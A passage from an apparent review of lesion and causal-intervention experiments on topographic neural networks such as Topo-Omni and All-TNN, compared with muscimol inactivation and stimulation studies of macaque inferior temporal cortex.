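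The wiring cost produced a useful map only when combined with restrictions on excitation and inhibition. Blauch and colleagues compared seven versions of the network and found that adding excitatory-only connections between areas was enough to produce maps as well organized as the full model's.

Their explanation is that nearby units share many inputs, and if those inputs can only excite, the units' activity tends to rise together. But a network in which all units rose together could not tell anything apart, so training makes the correlation fade with distance, which produces a smooth map.

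The map reduced the network's accuracy very little. In the trends Blauch and colleagues fitted, a tenfold stronger wiring penalty cut the wiring cost about 17-fold and reduced accuracy by only about 0.4 percent of its value. The regions for each domain also lined up from one area to the next, because connections are shortest between units at matching positions. Their location on the sheet depended on the random starting weights, so researchers have to locate the face region again in each trained network.

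### Circular lesions

Blauch and colleagues made focal lesions in the last of the three areas, each centred on the peak of selectivity for one domain. A 20 percent lesion, or about 205 units, has a radius of about 8 units, so it spans half the width of the sheet. The researchers chose the peaks to imitate patients with the most specific deficits, which gave each domain a good chance of showing a deficit specific to it.

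Each lesion significantly impaired all three domains, but it impaired its target domain significantly more than the other two. In a Carnegie Mellon University article, Blauch said there was "some residual damage to the other domains" but that it was small compared with the damage to the preferred domain.

Three lesions of equal size each hurt a different domain most, so there is a double dissociation between every pair of domains. Differences in how fragile the domains are therefore can't explain the result.

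Differences in the intact scores cannot explain the double dissociation, in which faces suffered most from one lesion and scenes from another. Blauch and colleagues measured each loss as a percentage of the intact score for the same domain. A loss of 10 points is 12 percent of the intact face score but 15 percent of the intact scene score, so this measure could make scenes look more vulnerable, but it would do so for every lesion.

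The confidence intervals came from resampling test trials, so they show that the collateral damage was not due to the particular trials in the test. They don't measure how much the damage would vary between networks with different starting weights, which would require lesioning several trained networks.

### Could there still be a module?

Collateral damage from a disc-shaped lesion is compatible with strict modules if the disc does not fit inside a single module. Suppose the three domains divided the last area into equal modules of about 341 units each. A disc of 205 units, which is 16 units across, would fit inside a compact module but not inside a strip 32 units long and 11 wide. A lesion centred on the strip would spill into neighbouring modules and impair other domains, even though every module had a sharp border. A module in several scattered pieces would cause the same problem.

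Blauch and colleagues therefore repeated the test with lesions of the same size, but disabled units in order of their selectivity. If the face module were a strip of 341 units, all 205 disabled units could come from inside it, and the lesion should not directly reduce performance on objects or scenes.

As with the circular lesions, the target domain had the largest deficit, and the other two had smaller but significant ones. Blauch and colleagues conclude that irregular regions may explain some, but not all, of the collateral damage from the circular lesions. They consider the network highly specialized but not strictly modular.

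That is the most natural reading, but a defender of modules could reply that the module might be smaller than the lesion. If only 100 units were devoted to faces, the ranking would select those 100 and another 105 that also serve other domains. A 20 percent lesion can't rule this out, but a much smaller one could.

Silencing a fifth of the units might also disturb the healthy ones, including any used only for scenes. Units in the last area exchange signals with each other, and layer normalization rescales their activity using the average and spread across a whole layer. This is a concrete version of Farah's objection to the locality assumption.

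The ranking may also pick the wrong units, since selectivity isn't the same as importance. This can be partly checked in the network's last area, which connects directly to the output units. For each unit in that area, Blauch and colleagues averaged the weights of its connections to the 100 outputs of a domain, which indicates how much the network relies on that unit for that domain. These averages had correlations above 0.7 with the units' mean responses to the domain, so the network does mostly rely on the units that respond strongly. But a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation, so some units may respond strongly and matter little, or the reverse.

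Blauch and colleagues reduced the area's responses to objects to two main dimensions and found the direction that best separated animate from inanimate objects, with a score of 0.92. The units that contributed most to this direction were in the object region, but some units in the face cluster also contributed. These face-selective units therefore carry information about whether an object is animate, which is a more direct reason to expect overlap.

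If the network uses that information, a face lesion should impair animal recognition more than tool recognition. An average over all 100 object categories would hide this difference, so scoring each category separately would be worthwhile. A larger deficit for animals would also suggest that the collateral damage comes from shared features rather than a general disturbance.

### Information outside the preferred region

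Lesions show which units the network needs. To find out where information about each domain is available, Blauch and colleagues used a searchlight analysis, a method from brain imaging. For each unit in the last area, they took the nearest 102 units, or 10 percent of the sheet, and tried to tell apart categories from the same domain, such as hammers and screwdrivers, using only the activity of those units. They assigned the accuracy to the central unit, which gave a map of the available information for each domain.

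The information maps correlated strongly with the selectivity maps, so the face region was also the most useful for identifying whose face was in a picture. But every neighbourhood on the sheet performed substantially above chance in every domain, so even the units around the peak for scenes could help tell faces apart.

By itself, this is weak evidence against modules. The encoder extracts rich features from the picture, so almost any group of 102 units that receives them is likely to carry some information about every domain. The analysis can also detect weak signals that the network's output units ignore. The lesion results are stronger evidence, because the network gets worse at a domain when it loses units outside that domain's preferred region.

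The searchlight result also affects how to interpret the main deficit. After a lesion to the face region, the rest of the sheet may still contain information about faces, but the output units may use it poorly because they keep the weights they learned while the face region was working. The deficit therefore measures how much worse the existing network is at recognizing faces without the patch, rather than how much information about faces was lost.

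### All-TNN: lesions in a network with a map in every layer

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2025) describes All-TNN, a network with no separate encoder. It has six layers, each with its own sheet, and learned to sort pictures into 565 categories. Each unit in the early layers receives input from a small part of the picture, as in an ordinary convolutional network, but units in different places can learn different features. The researchers trained five networks at each of three values of α, the weight of the spatial loss.

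They made their lesions in the first layer, where units respond to edges of a particular tilt. To measure how varied the preferred tilts were, they sorted them into eight groups and calculated their entropy inside an 8-by-8 window that they moved across the sheet. The entropy is 0 when all the units in the window prefer the same tilt and about 2.08, its maximum, when all eight groups are equally common. It was highest near the middle of the sheet and lower towards the borders, where neighbouring units were more alike.

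If neighbouring units in a region do nearly the same thing, the region should be able to lose some of them with little effect. To test this, the researchers disabled either the quarter of units with the lowest entropy or the quarter with the highest. They did the same in an otherwise identical network trained without a spatial loss.

| Weight of the spatial loss (α) | Intact accuracy | After lowest-entropy lesion | After highest-entropy lesion |
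|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 30.5% | 21.1% |
| 10 | 35.9% | 29.1% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 10.1% |

With α at 10, lesioning the most uniform quarter of the layer reduced the network's accuracy by 19 percent, while lesioning the most varied quarter reduced it by 72 percent. In the network with no spatial loss, lesioning the most uniform quarter reduced accuracy more. Entropy was almost the same everywhere on that network's sheet, so it was a poor predictor of which units could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

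However, smoother maps did not have more spare units. The lowest-entropy lesion reduced accuracy by 12 percent of its intact value when α was 1, and by 31 percent when α was 100. Similar neighbouring units are not necessarily replaceable, at least when a lesion removes many of them together.

The important region forms wherever the useful parts of the pictures usually fall, not at a fixed place on the sheet. To test whether the varied units mattered only because they lay in the middle, where photographs usually show the main object, the researchers trained another network on pictures shifted 30 pixels towards the bottom right. The region of varied, high-entropy units shifted in the same direction. Disabling the most varied quarter of the units reduced accuracy from 25 to 3.5 percent, while disabling the most uniform quarter reduced it only to 22.1 percent.

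These results are about redundancy. They don't show whether any category is localized, because the researchers measured accuracy over all categories together and so couldn't detect a selective deficit. Each first-layer unit also receives input from only a small part of the image, so a lesion there is more like a blind spot than the loss of a face region.

Training also affects how well a network withstands lesions. The 2023 preprint of *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* disabled half of the units, and the network kept 91 percent of its intact accuracy after the low-entropy lesion and 58 percent after the high-entropy one. The published version disabled only a quarter of the units, but its networks with α at 10 kept just 81 and 28 percent.

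The earlier networks were trained with dropout, which randomly turned off a fifth of the units at each training step. The published training procedure doesn't list it. Dropout prepares a network to work with missing units, so it may explain some of the difference, although other training settings also changed. Researchers who compare lesions across models should check whether the networks were trained with dropout.

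The preprint also proposed lesioning the face-selective units in the later layers to model brain damage. The published article repeats the proposal but reports only the first-layer lesions. The last layer contains clusters for faces, tools and places, so a lesion there would test localization in a network with a map in every layer.

Such an experiment would need two adjustments. The published selectivity formula uses the absolute difference between a unit's responses to faces and to other pictures, so a unit that responds unusually weakly to faces can score as high as one that responds strongly. Researchers would have to separate the two before choosing which units to disable. The face pictures also came from outside the network's training set, so researchers would have to train All-TNN to tell people apart before they could measure a loss of face recognition like the one in the interactive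 topographic network.

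## Do larger and newer topographic models give sharper deficits?

In the interactive topographic network, lesions to the face region also impaired object and scene recognition. Two 2026 studies of more modern architectures report results that look cleaner. AlKhamissi and colleagues nearly abolished face identification in Topo-Omni, a model with about 3 billion parameters, while largely sparing the other categories they tested. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, found that a spatial loss gave small groups of units more influence over a vision transformer's output. Neither study made a focal lesion, and this difference in method may explain much of the sharpness.

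### How Topo-Omni gets its sheet

Topo-Omni started as Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts images, sound and text. It has a vision encoder and an audio encoder with 32 layers each, and a 36-layer language module that combines their outputs and writes the answer. After every layer, AlKhamissi and colleagues inserted a matrix W that converts the layer's activations into the activations of units on a grid, and another matrix that converts them back for the next layer. Each grid has as many units as the layer has activations, so W is square.

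They laid the grids of successive layers end to end, put the vision and audio sheets side by side, and placed the language sheet on top. A neighbourhood on the combined sheet can therefore include units from several layers, or from both vision and language.

Each W began as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, plus random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001. The sheet therefore started in the arbitrary order of the original layers, and training had to create the map. The researchers trained on only 4,364 videos. The spatial loss was the correlation loss in 100 sampled neighbourhoods per step. For the task loss, they had the original model caption the videos and trained Topo-Omni to reproduce the captions, which kept it close to the original.

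Topo-Omni scored 43.8 percent on OmniBench, a test that requires a model to interpret images, sound and text together. A version with the same fine-tuning but no spatial loss scored 43.7 percent, and the original model scored 43.4 percent. Differences in overall ability therefore can't explain how Topo-Omni responds to damage.

### Suppressing and driving the face region

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a localizer with videos of faces and objects to identify a face region of 339 units in the vision encoder. When they suppressed the most selective 10 percent of these units, the model's accuracy at categorizing new pictures fell to nearly zero for faces but stayed largely the same for bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the body, scene and object regions in turn reduced accuracy on faces only modestly.

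Driving units gave similar results. The researchers pushed between 5 and 30 percent of a region's units towards the typical response to that region's category. When they drove 15 percent of the units in the face region, the model answered "face" for nearly every picture. Driving the other regions had much weaker effects.

From this they conclude that face recognition depends on a localized cluster and not on selective units elsewhere. However, their suppression results cover fewer than half of the combinations needed to compare all four categories:

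| Suppressed region | Faces | Bodies | Scenes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Near zero | Largely preserved | Largely preserved | Largely preserved |
| Bodies | Modest reduction | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scenes | Modest reduction | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Objects | Modest reduction | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The face results form a single dissociation, with three control sites showing that the face deficit depends on which site is suppressed. A double dissociation would also require, for example, that suppressing the scene region impairs performance on scenes more than on faces, but the researchers don't report how suppressing that region affects performance on scenes. The supplement adds no suppression results for other categories.

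The control suppressions may also have been weaker, because suppression pushes weakly selective units less than strongly selective ones. On average, the response to a region's preferred category exceeded its response to the other categories by 0.36 standard deviations in the face region, 0.21 in the body and scene regions, and 0.14 in the object region. If the most selective units in each region differ in the same proportions as these averages, the object region was pushed only about 40 percent as hard as the face region, relative to the normal variation in its activity. This could also explain why driving the other regions had weaker effects.

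Even 0.36 is a small difference. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a typical unit in the face region responds more to a random face than to a random non-face picture only about 60 percent of the time. A group of such units can still be informative, since averaging 25 of them would raise the figure to 90 percent if they varied independently. Neighbours in a smooth map vary together, so the real gain would be smaller.

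The body region also shows why a region's strong response is poor evidence that the model needs it. The region responded about as much to faces as to bodies, yet suppressing it barely affected face identification. The model may not need this region for faces, or the intervention may have pushed the region's activity away from what is typical of bodies in particular, leaving its face signal mostly intact.

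### Why suppression gives a clean deficit

In the earlier two-unit example of suppression, subtracting the face direction moves the average face response from (5, 3) to (1, 2), the average for everything else. This always happens at λ = −1, because the direction is defined as the gap between the two averages. Faces now resemble non-faces. Responses to other pictures move further from the face pattern, so a chair is less likely than before to be mistaken for a face.

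The subtraction also preserves the differences between pictures. Suppose pictures of two chairs produce (1, 2) and (2, 2). After suppression they produce (−3, 1) and (−2, 1), which differ by the same amount. A lesion that sets both units to zero would turn both into (0, 0) and erase the difference. If the units help to tell chairs apart, suppression mostly preserves that information, although later layers may handle the shifted values badly. Suppression should therefore cause less collateral damage than a lesion of the same units.

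Likewise, if two people's faces produced different activity in these units before the subtraction, they still do afterward. The model may therefore have stopped labeling images as faces without losing the information that distinguishes one face from another. In the interactive topographic network, by contrast, the face recognition task was to tell 100 people apart.

The near-zero score also suggests a change in how the model answers, not just a loss of information. A model that couldn't recognize faces and guessed evenly among four categories would still be right 25 percent of the time. But a lesioned model might default to another category instead of guessing evenly, so a low score alone can't show whether it lost the information or only stopped answering "face". Asking the suppressed model whether two photographs show the same person would help, because that task doesn't require it to choose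 the word "face".

Finally, the experiment does not include a matched intervention on the version without a map. That version would be a good control, since AlKhamissi and colleagues found selective units of comparable number and strength in it, scattered across the sheet. They also note that a localizer makes similar interventions possible in models without a map. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle lesioned category-selective units in image networks trained without a spatial loss and found selective, dissociable recognition deficits. So a selective deficit in Topo-Omni is not by itself evidence that the spatial loss made faces more separable.

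### A patch of the sheet is a subspace of the layer

Unlike the sheets of most earlier topographic networks, Topo-Omni's sheet performs no computation of its own. Let h be a layer's activations, a list of d numbers. The activations on the sheet are s = W h, and a second matrix converts them back. For this second matrix, AlKhamissi and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse of W, which equals the ordinary inverse W⁻¹ if W has one. W almost certainly had an inverse at the start, when it was very close to the identity matrix, and training rarely makes a square matrix exactly non-invertible. In the intact model, the next layer then receives W⁻¹W h, which equals h.

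A focal lesion sets k of the sheet's activations to zero. Let M be a matrix that multiplies the lesioned units by 0 and the others by 1. The next layer then receives

h′ = W⁻¹ M W h

The lesion removes a k-dimensional subspace, which is the layer's activity along k particular directions, so h′ can vary in only d − k independent directions instead of the original d for h.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the two units on the sheet are s₁ = h₁ + 0.5h₂ and s₂ = h₂. If h is (3, 2), the sheet's values are (4, 2). Lesioning the first unit leaves (0, 2), which converts back to (−1, 2). If h is (0, 2), the sheet's values are (1, 2), and the lesion again leads to (−1, 2). The two inputs differ only in h₁, and after the lesion the next layer receives the same values for both. Every possible result of the lesion lies on the line h₁ = −0.5h₂.

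Lesioning the sheet does change the model, but anyone who knows W can make the same change without the sheet by multiplying the layer's activations by W⁻¹MW.

This also raises a doubt about the map. Since W and its inverse cancel out, training could in principle reduce the spatial loss by changing W alone, without affecting what the rest of the model computes. AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned the rest of the model too, so the spatial loss may have changed it, but their comparisons suggest that any change was small. The average correlation between the responses of selective regions and those of the corresponding human brain regions was 0.51 with the spatial loss and 0.49 without it.

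A direct check would apply Topo-Omni's trained W matrices to the activations of the version without a spatial loss, then calculate Moran's I. If similar clusters appeared, the map would mostly rearrange information the model already had.

Each unit in the interactive topographic network applies a nonlinear function to its own input, and the wiring cost depends on the length of the unit's connections, so the computation is tied to individual units and their positions. In Topo-Omni, by contrast, the units between the two matrices pass their values on unchanged unless an experimenter intervenes.

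The activations passed between a transformer's layers, called the residual stream, are also less tied to particular units than those inside a layer. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the adjacent weights without changing the function the model computes. No set of axes is special in principle, but some become special in practice, which earlier work attributes to the training algorithm Adam. W therefore defines one of many possible sets of axes, and the spatial loss favours a set in which neighbouring units respond similarly.

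### What the map adds

Researchers can already remove a subspace without a map. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes one method, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier can detect the concept.

LEACE, a newer method, calculates the smallest change that hides a concept from a linear classifier. For a concept that is either present or absent, it removes at most one direction, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). A focal lesion of 100 units removes 100 directions, so LEACE removes fewer directions to hide whether a picture contains a face.

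Nonlinear classifiers may still recover a concept after LEACE erases it, and the erasure can also remove information needed for related tasks. Lesioning patches can cause the second problem too. If the same direction helps to distinguish faces from objects and animals from tools, removing it harms both capabilities, wherever W places them on the sheet.

The map is useful mainly because it limits the experimenter's choice. Three numbers describe a disc on a given sheet, two for its centre and one for its radius. Specifying a 100-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional layer takes 100 × 900 = 90,000 numbers. With that many numbers to adjust, a search may find a subspace that has the desired effect for the wrong reason.

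*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates the danger with a network of three hidden units, shown here with simple numbers. Units A and C copy the input, and unit B is always zero. The output is C plus twice B, so A does not affect it. An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3.

We now run the network on 1, but copy over the value from the other run along the direction that mixes A and B equally. The activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the answer for the other input. Normally only C carries the signal to the output, but the patch has used A's signal to activate B, which is otherwise dormant. This makes the mixture of A and B appear to carry the signal.

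*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common this is in practice. The wider problem is well established, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions commonly push activity outside its normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual activity, but misleading if that activity triggers a hidden pathway. Driving has the same weakness. When it makes Topo-Omni answer "face" to a picture of a chair, the added activity may produce that answer through a pathway that real faces seldom use.

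A large effect does not rule this out. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn which part of a language model's activity to copy from one run to another. In one model reading movie reviews, copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the remaining parts must move it by −2. The excess came largely from training the method to maximize its effect.

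A disc chosen in advance leaves little room for such tuning, because nobody used face labels to train W. The map also lets researchers predict that the face deficit should shrink as a disc moves away from the face peak, which they could not predict from a list of selective units. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave up part of this advantage by ranking the units within each region and pushing them along a direction calculated from face pictures.

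### Sixteen units in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and uses attention to combine information from them. Ranka and colleagues trained nine vision transformers on about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. Their spatial loss sums the squared differences between the incoming weights of adjacent units, and they trained three models at each of three strengths of this loss. They applied it to the end of the attention step in each of the 12 layers, where 384 units form a 16-by-24 sheet.

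They then measured influence with activation patching. For each of 20 target classes, they found the 16 units that responded most strongly to pictures of that class. They copied these units' activations from one such picture into a run on a picture of another class and recorded how much the output score changed. They divided this change by the effect of patching 16 random units to get a ratio.

| Weight of the spatial loss (α) | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units |
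|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

The strongest spatial loss raised the ratio by 66 percent and reduced accuracy from 61.2 to 59.6 percent. Ranka and colleagues interpret this as influence becoming concentrated in spatial clusters, but the distances don't support such a strong reading. They chose the units by activation, without requiring them to be close together. Sixteen units picked at random would be 10.62 apart on average, and those in a compact 4-by-4 block would be 2.14 apart. The chosen units averaged 9.95 apart, which is only 8 percent of the way from a random scatter to a compact block.

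The results at α = 0.1 further weaken the link between influence and position. More than half of the rise in the ratio had already occurred by this point, but the units were only 0.7 percent closer together than in the ordinary network, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So something other than closeness must account for much of the added influence.

One possible explanation is that the networks used fewer dimensions. Capturing 95 percent of the variation in activity took 167 directions without the spatial loss and 142 at its strongest setting. When activity varies in fewer directions, a few strongly active units may carry a larger share of it, regardless of their location.

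*Beyond topography* found this effect to be stronger in an image network fine-tuned with a similar penalty on differences between neighbours' weights. At the stronger penalty setting, the effective number of dimensions in the topographic layer fell from 53 to 21, with no loss of accuracy. The penalty did organize the layer spatially, since strongly correlated units lay close together and Moran's I rose from about 0 to 0.72.

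But the same networks withstood random noise in their output weights better than networks without a map. If similar neighbours can partly compensate for each other, a small lesion might do less damage in a smooth map than in an ordinary network. A penalty on differences in activation, by contrast, made almost all units rise and fall together, and no local clusters formed. The type of spatial loss may therefore affect lesion results as much as model size. Topo-Omni's correlation loss also uses activations, but it rewards correlations that decline with distance, so it won't necessarily have the same effect.

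The statistical evidence for the vision transformers is limited because there are only three networks at each setting. Comparing the networks' averages across settings gives p = 0.082. Treating each combination of class and network as a separate observation gives 60 observations per setting and a p-value below 0.0001, but the 20 results from one network aren't independent because they share the same training. All three networks with the strongest spatial loss had ratios above 2.5, which is encouraging.

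The average selectivity of individual units barely changed, from 0.234 without the spatial loss to 0.236 at its strongest setting, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26 to 0.78 percent, equivalent to going from one unit in 384 to three. Ranka and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss organizes groups of units without changing single ones. That is possible, but their patching test measured only the size of the change in score, so a patch that lowered the target class's score would count as much as one that raised it.

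A smaller network did not show the same pattern. With 4 layers, the ratio was 1.19 without the spatial loss, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1. The spatial loss may concentrate influence only in networks above a certain size, but the smaller network also had a shorter training run, its weights grew abnormally at the strongest setting, and there was only one network per setting. Ranka and colleagues therefore treat depth as one hypothesis among several.

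### Comparing these interventions with a focal lesion

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that affects how selective a deficit looks.

| | Interactive topographic network | Topo-Omni | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of units | Disc around a peak, or rank by selectivity | Rank by selectivity within a region | Strongest activation for a class |
| Number of units | 20% of a layer | 10% of a region | 16 of 384 |
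| Intervention | Hold activity at zero | Subtract a category direction | Copy activity from another picture |
| What the test measures | Telling apart 300 categories, including 100 people | Naming the type of thing in a picture | Movement of an output score |
| Effects on other categories | Measured for every lesion | Measured only for the face region | Not measured |

The vision transformer experiment can't challenge the graded result because it didn't measure deficits. Patching in activity from the target class tests whether the 16 units are sufficient to change the output, not whether they are necessary. The researchers also don't report whether the patch changed the scores of unrelated classes, which would indicate collateral damage.

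Topo-Omni is more relevant, and its face deficit is selective by ordinary standards, though suppressing the other regions also caused modest losses in face identification. The model could explain why the deficit is still more selective than the interactive topographic network's, but the smaller intervention, the easier task and the subtraction of a face direction would each tend to make a deficit more selective in any network.

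Running both interventions on both models would separate these explanations. If subtracting a face direction from a few units of the interactive topographic network also spared objects and scenes, the method would explain the sharper result. If zeroing progressively larger discs on Topo-Omni's sheet abolished the ability to tell people apart before it affected anything else, the sharper result would be due to the model. Zeroing the same discs in the version without a map would then show how much of the model's effect comes from the spatial loss.

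## Do lesioned models behave like monkey and human visual cortex?

Lesioned topographic networks broadly behave like monkey and human visual cortex. In both the networks and monkey cortex, the position of a lesion predicts which kinds of recognition will suffer most, and one topographic model reproduces the main findings of several monkey experiments. But damage to one region of cortex often leaves part of a capability intact and often affects other capabilities too.

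### Silencing small regions of monkey cortex

Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, ran the biological experiment most like a focal lesion. They injected the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons by imitating an inhibitory transmitter. Each injection strongly suppressed a region about 2.5 mm wide for up to six hours. Because the drug wears off, they could compare each monkey's performance under the drug with its performance the day before and two days after.

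Most earlier experiments of this kind targeted clusters of face-selective neurons. Rajalingham and DiCarlo instead chose 25 sites regardless of what the neurons there preferred, and left faces out of the test. They wanted to know whether the rest of inferior temporal cortex is also specialized, or whether every part contributes equally to recognizing objects.

On each trial, a monkey saw a picture of a bear, an elephant, a dog, an airplane or a chair for a tenth of a second. The object's position, size and angle varied, and the background was an unrelated photograph. Two objects then appeared side by side, and the monkey had to look at the one it had just seen. Each pair of objects, such as dog and bear, counts as one discrimination. Most sessions tested six discriminations and some tested ten, in random order.

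The researchers measured performance on each discrimination with d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

For dog against bear, the hit rate is how often the monkey chooses the dog after seeing a dog, and the false alarm rate is how often it chooses the dog after seeing a bear. Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Rates of 84 and 16 percent become about 1 and −1, so their difference, d′, is about 2. If the monkey starts to favour dogs and the rates rise to 93 and 31 percent, d′ is still about 2, because the monkey tells the animals apart as well as before. If it can't tell them apart at all, the two rates are equal and d′ is 0.

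| Average change in d′ | All pictures | Object on the side opposite the injection |
|---|---|---|
| All discriminations | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| Most affected discrimination at each site | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Least affected discrimination at each site | −0.06 | −0.14 |

These deficits are small. For an unbiased monkey with a d′ of 2, a loss of 0.20 lowers accuracy from about 84 to 82 percent. Each injection silenced only a small region in one hemisphere, so a larger loss would have been surprising.

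Rajalingham and DiCarlo chose the most and least affected discriminations using half of the trials and measured the deficits on the other half, so the difference between the two isn't just the result of picking out extremes. They also ran 18 control experiments without injections and found no significant deficits.

The average fall of 0.06 in the least affected discrimination was not significant, but its standard error was 0.08, so the data are compatible with a real fall of about 0.2. The deficits were clearly selective, but the experiment can't show that any discrimination was completely unaffected.

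### How selective were the deficits?

To describe the whole pattern of deficits at a site, the researchers used a sparsity index:

A = (mean of x)² / mean of x²

sparsity index = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/N)

Here x is the list of deficits and N is the number of discriminations. The index is 0 if all the deficits are equal and 1 if only one discrimination is impaired. With six discriminations, it is 0.8 if two are equally impaired and 0.6 if three are.

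The average across the 25 sites was 0.71. Pure noise would score close to 1 on this index, because random errors can cancel out in the mean but not in the mean of the squares. Rajalingham and DiCarlo therefore simulated deficits with realistic noise and concluded that a typical site affects about a quarter of the discriminations. Applying the formula to equal deficits without noise would give about two fifths, so the exact share is uncertain, but the simulations did rule out uniform deficits.

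Different sites affected different discriminations, and averaged over all the sites, the deficits were about the same for every discrimination but one, so the pattern wasn't simply due to some discriminations being more fragile. After the researchers adjusted each deficit for the monkey's normal score, the deficits had almost no correlation with difficulty (0.06). Since the injections were of equal size, the differences between sites amount to a series of double dissociations.

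Lesioning each site in the interactive topographic network also caused a different pattern of deficits. The monkey result is in one way stronger evidence for a map, because the researchers hadn't chosen their sites for selectivity.

These results don't show that recognition depends entirely on one small region, or even on all of inferior temporal cortex. Rajalingham and DiCarlo describe earlier work in which removing the front part of this cortex from both sides of monkeys' brains reduced performance by only 10 to 15 percent, when a complete loss would have been 40 percent. Other areas may have taken over after the surgery, or the monkeys may not have needed to recognize objects from different angles to solve those tasks.

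### Distance and information

If inferior temporal cortex has a smooth map, silencing neighbouring sites should cause similar deficits. Rajalingham and DiCarlo tested this with 62 pairs of sites, each pair in the same monkey. For sites less than 1 mm apart, the correlation between the two patterns of deficits, adjusted for measurement noise, was 0.92. Similarity fell steadily with distance, and the fitted curve was 3.29 mm wide at half its height. Distance accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in similarity.

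Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the two injections silence many of the same neurons. Two circles 2.5 mm wide, with centres 1 mm apart, share about half their area. The researchers attribute their result to both this overlap and the tendency of neighbouring neurons to respond alike. A spatial loss encourages neighbouring units in a network to respond alike too.

At 11 of the sites, they had also recorded nearby neurons before the injection, so they could test which property of the neurons predicts the deficit, such as how strongly they respond or how well they distinguish the two objects. A neuron that fires 50 times a second for both dogs and bears responds strongly but doesn't help tell them apart, while one that fires 12 times a second for dogs and 4 for bears responds weakly but is more useful.

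How well nearby neurons distinguished the objects predicted the deficits. Neither the strength of their responses nor recordings from distant neurons did. Rajalingham and DiCarlo warn that a cluster that responds strongly to a group of stimuli may not help tell those stimuli apart.

The units that a face localizer selects may not be the ones that distinguish one person from another, which matters when choosing where to lesion a network. Researchers could rank units by how well they distinguish individual people, and check whether lesioning the top-ranked units does more damage than lesioning the units that the localizer selects.

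### Reproducing monkey experiments on a model's sheet

*Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) proposed using the selective deficits caused by inactivating small regions of IT cortex as a quantitative test for models of object recognition. *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) applied tests of this kind to a topographic vision network with a correlation loss.

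A drug dose or an electric current has no direct equivalent in a network, so Schrimpf and colleagues built what they call perturbation modules for muscimol, electrical stimulation, and suppression with light (in neurons made sensitive to it). Each module takes the details of an intervention, such as the amount of muscimol, and calculates how much activity should change at each distance from the site. The researchers apply that change to the units on the model's sheet and compare the model's resulting choice with the monkeys' behaviour. They set the modules using only measurements of neural activity, without fitting them to the behaviour they were trying to predict.

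The models were tested on five findings from four monkey studies. The topographic model matched all five, while a model with a random layout matched only one. In one study, researchers suppressed neurons with muscimol or light while monkeys sorted faces by gender. In another, Rajalingham and DiCarlo used muscimol while monkeys discriminated between objects. In the other two, researchers stimulated neurons electrically while monkeys distinguished faces from other objects or identified particular faces.

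The random layout is a useful control because a local intervention on it affects an arbitrary mixture of units, much as a scattered lesion does. Its failure to reproduce these experiments suggests that a model needs clusters to do so. But many kinds of topographic network have clusters, so the result doesn't show that the correlation loss is the right account of how cortex forms its maps.

The test was also qualitative, since the model passed if it reproduced a study's central finding for objects on the opposite side of the visual field from the intervention, even if the size of the effect was wrong. In a stricter test, researchers would silence discs at 25 random positions on the model's sheet and run it on the same discrimination tasks as the monkeys. They could then compare the model's sparsity index with 0.71 and check whether the similarity of its deficits falls with distance at the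 same rate as in the monkeys.

### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey

Schrimpf and colleagues compared their model with experiments others had already finished. In October 2025, Mehrer and colleagues used a topographic model to plan new experiments. They stimulated neurons instead of silencing them, so they tested sufficiency rather than necessity.

They first had to match the model's sheet to the cortex of each of two monkeys. They recorded from grids of electrodes in inferior temporal cortex while the monkeys viewed 4,000 computer-generated images. They then showed the model the same images and moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes around its sheet until the simulated responses matched the recorded ones as closely as possible. This linked every real electrode to a position on the sheet.

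For each candidate electrode, the researchers generated sequences of seven images that gradually changed in the way that most affected the neurons at that site. A monkey saw one image from a sequence and then chose whether that image looked more like the first or the last in the sequence. On half the trials, a weak current flowed through the electrode. The researchers simulated this task in the model and used the results to select the electrodes and image sequences with the largest predicted effects.

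In the first experiment, the model's predictions of how much stimulation would shift the two monkeys' choices had a correlation of 0.53 with the observed shifts, accounting for about 28 percent of the variation. However, the model overestimated the effects, and the average shift was not significantly greater than zero.

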